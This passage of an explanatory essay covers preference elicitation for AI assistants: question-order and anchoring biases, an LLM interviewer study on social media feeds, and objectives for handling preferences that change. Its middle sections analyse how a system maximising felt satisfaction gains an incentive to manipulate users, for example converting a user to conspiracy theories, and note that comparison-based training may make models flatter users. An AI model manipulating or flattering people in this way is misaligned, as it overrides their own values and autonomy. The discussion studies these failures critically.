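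With a fixed questionnaire, she would face the same questions in both cases. An adaptive elicitor also uses her first answer to choose its next question, so after she says C, it has no reason to ask about A again. Later questions may also fail to undo the effect of the first. Ariely and colleagues had 44 people consider payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises, one price per noise, in rising or falling order. For the third noise, people who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. The first price still had more influence than the latest. An elicitor whose model ignores the order of the answers would miss this effect.

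Adaptive methods also tend to choose questions that the principal finds hard. Suppose the elicitor makes the official choose between A and a plan that scores k on both criteria, and halves the remaining range of k after each answer. The value of k starts at 5, moves to 2.5 or 7.5, and then to 3.75 or 6.25. The official has no preference when k is between 3.4 and 6.6, and two or three of the first four questions fall in this gap, compared with an average of 1.3 if the elicitor picked k at random. The search always ends somewhere in the gap, and her forced answers determine where. Keswani and colleagues found that answers about kidney patients were least stable on the comparisons people found hardest. Choosing is also most likely to change a preference in these cases.

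Asking people to compare options that should appeal to them almost equally can bias estimates of their preferences, even if those preferences are fixed. John Hauser and Olivier Toubia showed this in 2005 for conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to estimate how much each feature of a product matters to people. Some versions ask how strongly a person prefers one product to another, and use earlier answers to pick products that should be almost equally attractive. Hauser and Toubia found that this overstates the importance of minor features relative to major ones. In their data, the bias was about as large as the ordinary errors in people's answers.

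The bias arises because an error in one answer affects the next question. Suppose a point of speed is worth 2 points of coverage to the official, but when asked, she says 3 or 1 equally often. The elicitor then chooses an amount of extra speed that, based on her answer, should be worth the same to her as 6 extra points of coverage, and asks how much she would prefer the speed to the coverage.

| Her first answer | Extra speed in the next question | Average estimate after both answers |
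|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 points | 2.20 |
| 1 | 6 points | 1.97 |

These estimates use least squares, which assumes that errors in the second answer average out. The larger amount of speed makes the second answer more informative, so it corrects a low first answer better than a high one, and the overall average is 2.09 instead of 2. If the elicitor had fixed the second question in advance, the average would have been exactly 2.

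### Interviews about social media feeds

A language model that interviews people can influence them with examples as well as questions. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the posts they would like to see in a social media feed. Half then answered questions from a GPT-5-based interviewer about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half received written advice on what to consider and wrote a second description themselves. Everyone then compared a feed based on their first description with one based on the second.

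| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| From written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, but the ratings don't show whether it uncovered preferences or created them. One participant's first description named little more than two sports teams. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some fan excitement. The participant answered "factual", marked this as essential, and later preferred the factual feed because the other contained too many opinions. The participant may have always disliked opinionated posts or may have started to notice them after the question.

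There is some evidence that the interview changed people's standards. People who took it rated the posts from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. But people rated both feeds in the same sitting, so the first may also have looked worse next to a better one. To test whether an interview shapes preferences or uncovers existing ones, researchers could vary the interviewer's examples at random and see whether people's descriptions follow them.

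Popowski and colleagues report that participants often adopted or even copied the suggestions, and conclude that suggestions help form preferences. Because many people struggled to describe a feed without help, they advise designers to keep offering suggestions but present them as provisional, and to let people revise earlier answers, compare alternatives and say "not sure". People sometimes answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and treating such answers as firm can make the result too narrow. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive.

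### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can do | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Makes the effects of order measurable across many principals | Doesn't remove the effect for one principal, and gives up the savings from adaptive questions |
| Several question formats | Shows when choosing and pricing lead to different recommendations | Takes more questions, and doesn't show which format to trust |
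| A chance to revise | Lets the principal reconsider an answer after seeing where it leads | Takes time, and she may simply repeat herself to be consistent |
| Neutral information first | Leaves less for a suggestion to fill in | Takes time, and someone must decide what to describe and in what order |
| Provisional answers | Stops one early answer from ruling out an option | Leaves the elicitor less certain, so it needs more answers or a compromise |

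Information and revision may not be enough. In the experiment with nine rounds, people had heard the noise before they priced it. After each price, they also said whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and were told to reconsider if their answers didn't fit the price. The first price still had a large effect. This check finds careless answers, but someone who has settled on an arbitrary price will pass it. It may be more useful to show the official the case for the other side, such as what commuters would lose under plan C, before asking whether she wants to change her answer.

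Treating an early answer as provisional sometimes does little harm. If the official says C after hearing about the village, an elicitor who still allows for any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would recommend B. If her weight was 0.4 all along, B is 0.3 points worse for her than C. If she said C only because of the village story and would otherwise have settled on 0.6, B is 1.3 points better.

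## Which preferences to act on after they change

An elicitor can know exactly how a person's preferences changed and still not know which ones to act on. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve. Asking Alice more questions about food would only confirm that her preferences had changed.

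The same problem arises if the bus official's weight on speed moves from 0.3 in spring to 0.7 in autumn, which changes her best plan from C to A. Methods for tracking drift are built on the assumption that the latest preferences are the ones to act on. That is usually sensible, but Alice gave her first instruction to stop the assistant from acting on her latest preferences.

### Earlier and later selves

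In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz gave the classic case for binding one's later self. He showed that people who value outcomes less the later they come will generally want to abandon their plans, unless they discount later outcomes at a constant rate. Suppose fast food gives Alice 6 points of pleasure and later does 10 points of harm to her health, and she counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. In the morning, ordering it for dinner is worth 3 − 5 = −2. At dinner the pleasure is immediate, so ordering is worth 6 − 5 = 1. Someone who foresees this can commit herself in advance, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that she will actually follow.

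It isn't obvious why the assistant should follow Alice's morning preference over her dinner preference, since both are hers. One reason is that she holds the morning view at every time of day except dinner, including the next morning. But a commitment can outlast its purpose. If her doctor has since told her to gain weight, the assistant may be enforcing an instruction that she would no longer give at any time of day.

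Strotz's argument suits preferences that flip back and forth better than ones that change for good. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He no longer wants this, and most people think the old desire gives him no reason to write poems now. Yet many of them also think prudence requires him to care about desires he will have later. If the timing of a desire doesn't matter, his past desires should count too, and if it does matter, it is unclear why he must care about future ones.

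One reply is that people can dismiss many past desires because they have since rejected the judgements behind them, not because the desires are past. But some past wishes seem to keep their authority. Parfit also described a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. She may feel that the older man cannot release her from a promise to the younger one. But the older man has to live with the result, and such a promise lets people bind their older selves for decades.

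L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices that change what a person values, such as having a child. Beforehand, she can't know what the experience will be like, and afterwards she may care about different things, so she has no settled utility to consult. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to discover the life and preferences that the choice will bring. Critics reply that she can learn from people who have already made the choice, and can treat her future utility as one more uncertainty, much as an elicitor treats w. Paul worries that if she relies on averages about other people, she is no longer deciding from her own point of view. Later approval doesn't settle the matter either, because parents may be glad they had children and childless people may be glad they didn't.

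In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person as something like a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and favours the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities. Past selves get some weight, partly because later selves benefit from sacrifices that earlier ones made. If the official's spring self has weight p and her autumn self has weight 1 − p, the calculation is the same as for a single official whose weight on speed is 0.7 − 0.4p. Plan A is best if p is below 0.34, plan C if p is above 0.66, and plan B, the compromise, if p is in between.

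Someone has to choose p, because the utilities don't determine it. The utilities also need a common scale, which the axioms of utility theory don't provide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds an objection from the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Marya Schechtman that treating someone as a collection of moments ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. When Alice reconsiders her diet, she can have reasons for the change and take responsibility for it, rather than arbitrating between strangers.

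### When the assistant causes the change

An assistant can also cause the preference change it then responds to. In a second version of the example, Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues model such cases by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts over many steps. There, each action moves the world from one state s to another, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The extended model adds the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Taking action a in s and θ leads to s′ and θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give the step when her cognitive state is θ,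 even if she was in a different one when the step took place. In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available learning method would infer from her while she is in θ, so it reflects moods and false beliefs as well as lasting values.

Under their definition, a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her preferences.

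The paper's main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. If exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and he returns to normal if the exposure stops.

| | Score for leaving him alone | Score for exposing him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises satisfaction as Bob feels it at each moment. Over H steps, leaving him alone scores 10H, and exposing him every time scores −100 + 100(H − 1). With two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and exposing him scores 0. With three, leaving him alone scores 30 and exposing him scores 100. The system therefore converts him if its horizon is longer than two steps.

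The same thing can happen with the buses. Suppose the town has plan B, the official's weight on speed is 0.3, and a month of living with plan A would raise it permanently to 1, while no other plan would change it. Plan C is worth 6.6 points a month to her, while plan A is worth 3.4 in the first month and 9 a month after that. C's total is ahead by 13.2 to 12.4 after two months, but A's is ahead by 21.4 to 19.8 after three. By her original weight, A is worth 3.2 points a month less than C, yet she would report no regret if surveyed after the change. The gain comes from making her preferences more extreme. An official with a weight of 0.5 can get at most 5.5 points a month from any plan, while one who cares only about speed gets 9 from plan A.

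Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. They prove that if long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influencing the person to change is always optimal over a long enough horizon. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. For example, misleading headlines get clicks immediately and erode trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step has an incentive to use them.

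A system's real horizon can also be longer than it appears. Suppose a video site picks each video to maximise predicted viewing time for the whole session, which Carroll and colleagues say YouTube was doing in 2016. If the site keeps retraining on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

Maximising felt satisfaction can override a preference that both selves share. In another of their examples, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. But over two steps, influencing her once and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25, while doing nothing twice scores 5 + 5 = 10. Subtracting 20 from both of the influenced self's scores leaves her preferences unchanged but removes the incentive to influence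 her, so the incentive came entirely from comparing the two selves' scores as if they were on the same scale.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could maximise instead. The table shows what a system would do under each objective, both with Bob and with the official over a year. In Bob's case, the system starts from his original state and looks more than two steps ahead, except under the one-step objective.

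| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | The official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Builds A |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Builds A |
| One step ahead | The person's now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Builds C |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Builds C |
| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Builds C |
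| Privileged | One self that the designer selects | Depends on the designer | Builds C or A |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Builds C |
| Unanimous | Every self that the system could bring about | Leaves him alone | Keeps B |

The first two objectives let a system influence people's preferences without restriction. Systems that learn to recommend posts by maximising clicks over time come close to the real-time objective. The final objective assumes that people judge best in retrospect, but a system optimising it would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because Bob, once converted, scores his own conversion at 100. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished replies is similar, which may help explain why such models flatter their users. A system optimising the one-step objective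 avoids converting Bob only because the reward comes later, and it would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them.

The initial objective can lock in whatever preferences the system finds. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and turn him back into one if he recovers. Periodically asking him what he wants may not help, because he will ask for the same thing. The objective can also cause people to lose the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it once he is one. A system that serves Derek's original preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores every step at −10.

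Using natural shifts would at least allow for growth that happens without the system. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept longing to be a poet if left alone. The privileged objective is only as good as the designer's choice of which self to privilege, and how to make that choice was the original problem.

The last two objectives forbid nearly everything in Carroll and colleagues' examples. In the bus example, the constrained objective still allows building C, because C doesn't change the official's weight. In the examples of Bob, Derek and most of the others, it allows only inaction.

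### A veto for every possible self

The unanimous objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score as judged by a person in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This has the form of Bewley's rule for keeping the status quo, except that the set now describes the people she could become instead of what she cannot settle today.

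The rule sometimes allows the system to act. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible version of Taylor ranks staying stuck last. The system may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

More often it recommends doing nothing, even in the official's case. She prefers C to the existing plan B by 1.1 points, and would still prefer it if the town built it. But an official with a weight of 1 would lose 4.5 points from the change, so the rule keeps B. Her weight would reach 1 only if the assistant built A, so the rule rejects the plan she wants because of a preference she will never have. The rule also becomes stricter as the assistant becomes more persuasive, since each new preference it could talk her into is another that can rule out a plan. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers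 should reconsider whether to build the system at all, which is good advice for a feed of conspiracy theories but less helpful to a town that needs better buses.

As with Bewley's rule, much depends on what counts as the status quo. If Alice's assistant didn't exist, she would presumably order the fast food herself, so inaction might mean that she gets it. If the baseline is her standing instruction, inaction means refusing. The choice of baseline practically decides the case before anyone has compared her preferences. In their news feed example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

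They also argue that no formula of this kind can be right in every case. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action has to treat the two cases alike, even though many people would approve of the nudge and object to Bob's conversion.

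Asking Bob how strongly he feels wouldn't solve this. The original Bob could report an objection strong enough to outweigh any number of later steps, and the converted Bob could respond by reporting stronger approval.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences, and they try to limit how this happens. They propose maximising an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints, an approach they call constructive alignment.

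1. Conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays within a limit.
2. Her final preferences endorse what happened, so that looking back she would not much prefer an alternative that was readily available.
3. Her preferences stay within a set distance of where a chosen baseline would have taken them.
4. Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow on average.
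5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

Bob's conversion would satisfy the second constraint, because the converted Bob has no complaint, and so would plan A for the official. Final preferences can therefore be one check among several, but not the whole objective. The fourth constraint can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their scores are identical, because his new preferences presumably rest on false beliefs and hers don't. It doesn't help in the official's case, because the official's weight can change without any factual error.

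The formulas for the third constraint don't quite do what is intended. Kanwal and Tran describe one of its limits as a cap on the speed of change, but it measures the distance from the baseline at each moment. With a cap of 0.25 and a baseline in which the official's weight stays the same, an assistant could move her weight by 0.2 overnight but could never move it by 0.3, however slowly. The formula also compares only averages, so if a campaign were equally likely to move her weight from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, the measured influence would be zero because her average weight would still be 0.5. Both faults look fixable, for example by measuring the change from one step to the next and comparing whole distributions.

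Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor rather than no intervention. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also concede that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements. In practice, the designers make much of that decision when they choose the baseline and the limits.

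### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that satisfying preferences should be the goal. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters to someone. If Alice changes her mind after learning new facts, an assistant can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But if her values themselves change, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, and the assistant needs something other than preferences to choose between them.

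They propose instead that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those norms. In their sketch, a good general assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. It recognises that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. They argue that existing training already works partly in this way, because the people who compare a model's replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it.

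Some versions of Alice's case are easy because the helper has a settled role. A waiter should bring what she orders, and a dietitian should remind her of her plan, and neither has to decide which preference is really hers. A general assistant has no settled role. Respect for her values may favour refusing the order, while respect for her autonomy favours placing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow "normatively acceptable" kinds of change and rule out manipulation, but people disagree about which changes are acceptable. The advantage of their approach is that people can argue about this openly before it affects any one person. People deciding Alice's case would still need to know something about her preferences, including whether she wanted a strict assistant.

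### What to ask, and when

Each approach gives someone the authority to decide whether a change of preference counts, and each needs different answers from the principal.

| Approach | Who decides | What to ask Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the later self | Her earlier self | Before she is tempted: should the assistant refuse if she asks for fast food? |
| Honour lasting wishes | Her earlier self, within the limits she set | Does she want to eat well even if she stops caring about it? |
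| Choose whether to be changed | Her present self, before the change | Does she want to find out what she would come to value? |
| Weigh all her selves | Whoever sets the weights | How good is each option, on the same scale, at several dates? |
| Require unanimity | Whoever defines inaction and lists the possible selves | Would she prefer the action to inaction under each set of preferences she might come to have? |
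| Limit influence | The designers, with a check by her final self | What does she want and believe now, at intervals, and looking back? |
| Follow the norms of a role | The people affected by the role | What role is she giving the assistant, and why does she want this? |

Alice can't reliably answer questions about preferences she doesn't have yet. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the answers from people who already have those preferences, which assumes that people with the same preferences make similar judgments. Weighing her past, present and future selves against each other and limiting influence on her preferences both require interviewing her repeatedly, and some apparent changes in her preferences will only be noise in her answers.

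The first two questions take little effort, but they work only if the assistant asks them early. When Alice first tells it to refuse unhealthy food, it could ask what to do if she changes her mind, and offer to refuse, obey, or wait a day and ask again. Her answer is a preference about how her preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model has no direct way to express such a preference, since its reward functions score what happens and not the change from one reward function to another.

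Waiting a day also provides evidence about whether the change will last. Suppose one in five of Alice's requests for fast food reflects a lasting change of mind, and she repeats all of those the next day but only a fifth of the others. A repeated request then reflects a lasting change 56% of the time, up from 20%. Because Alice gets what she later wants if she persists, the rule would not have satisfied Parfit's young Russian, who wanted his wife never to give in. For someone who only wants protection from a passing craving, a mistaken refusal affects just one dinner.
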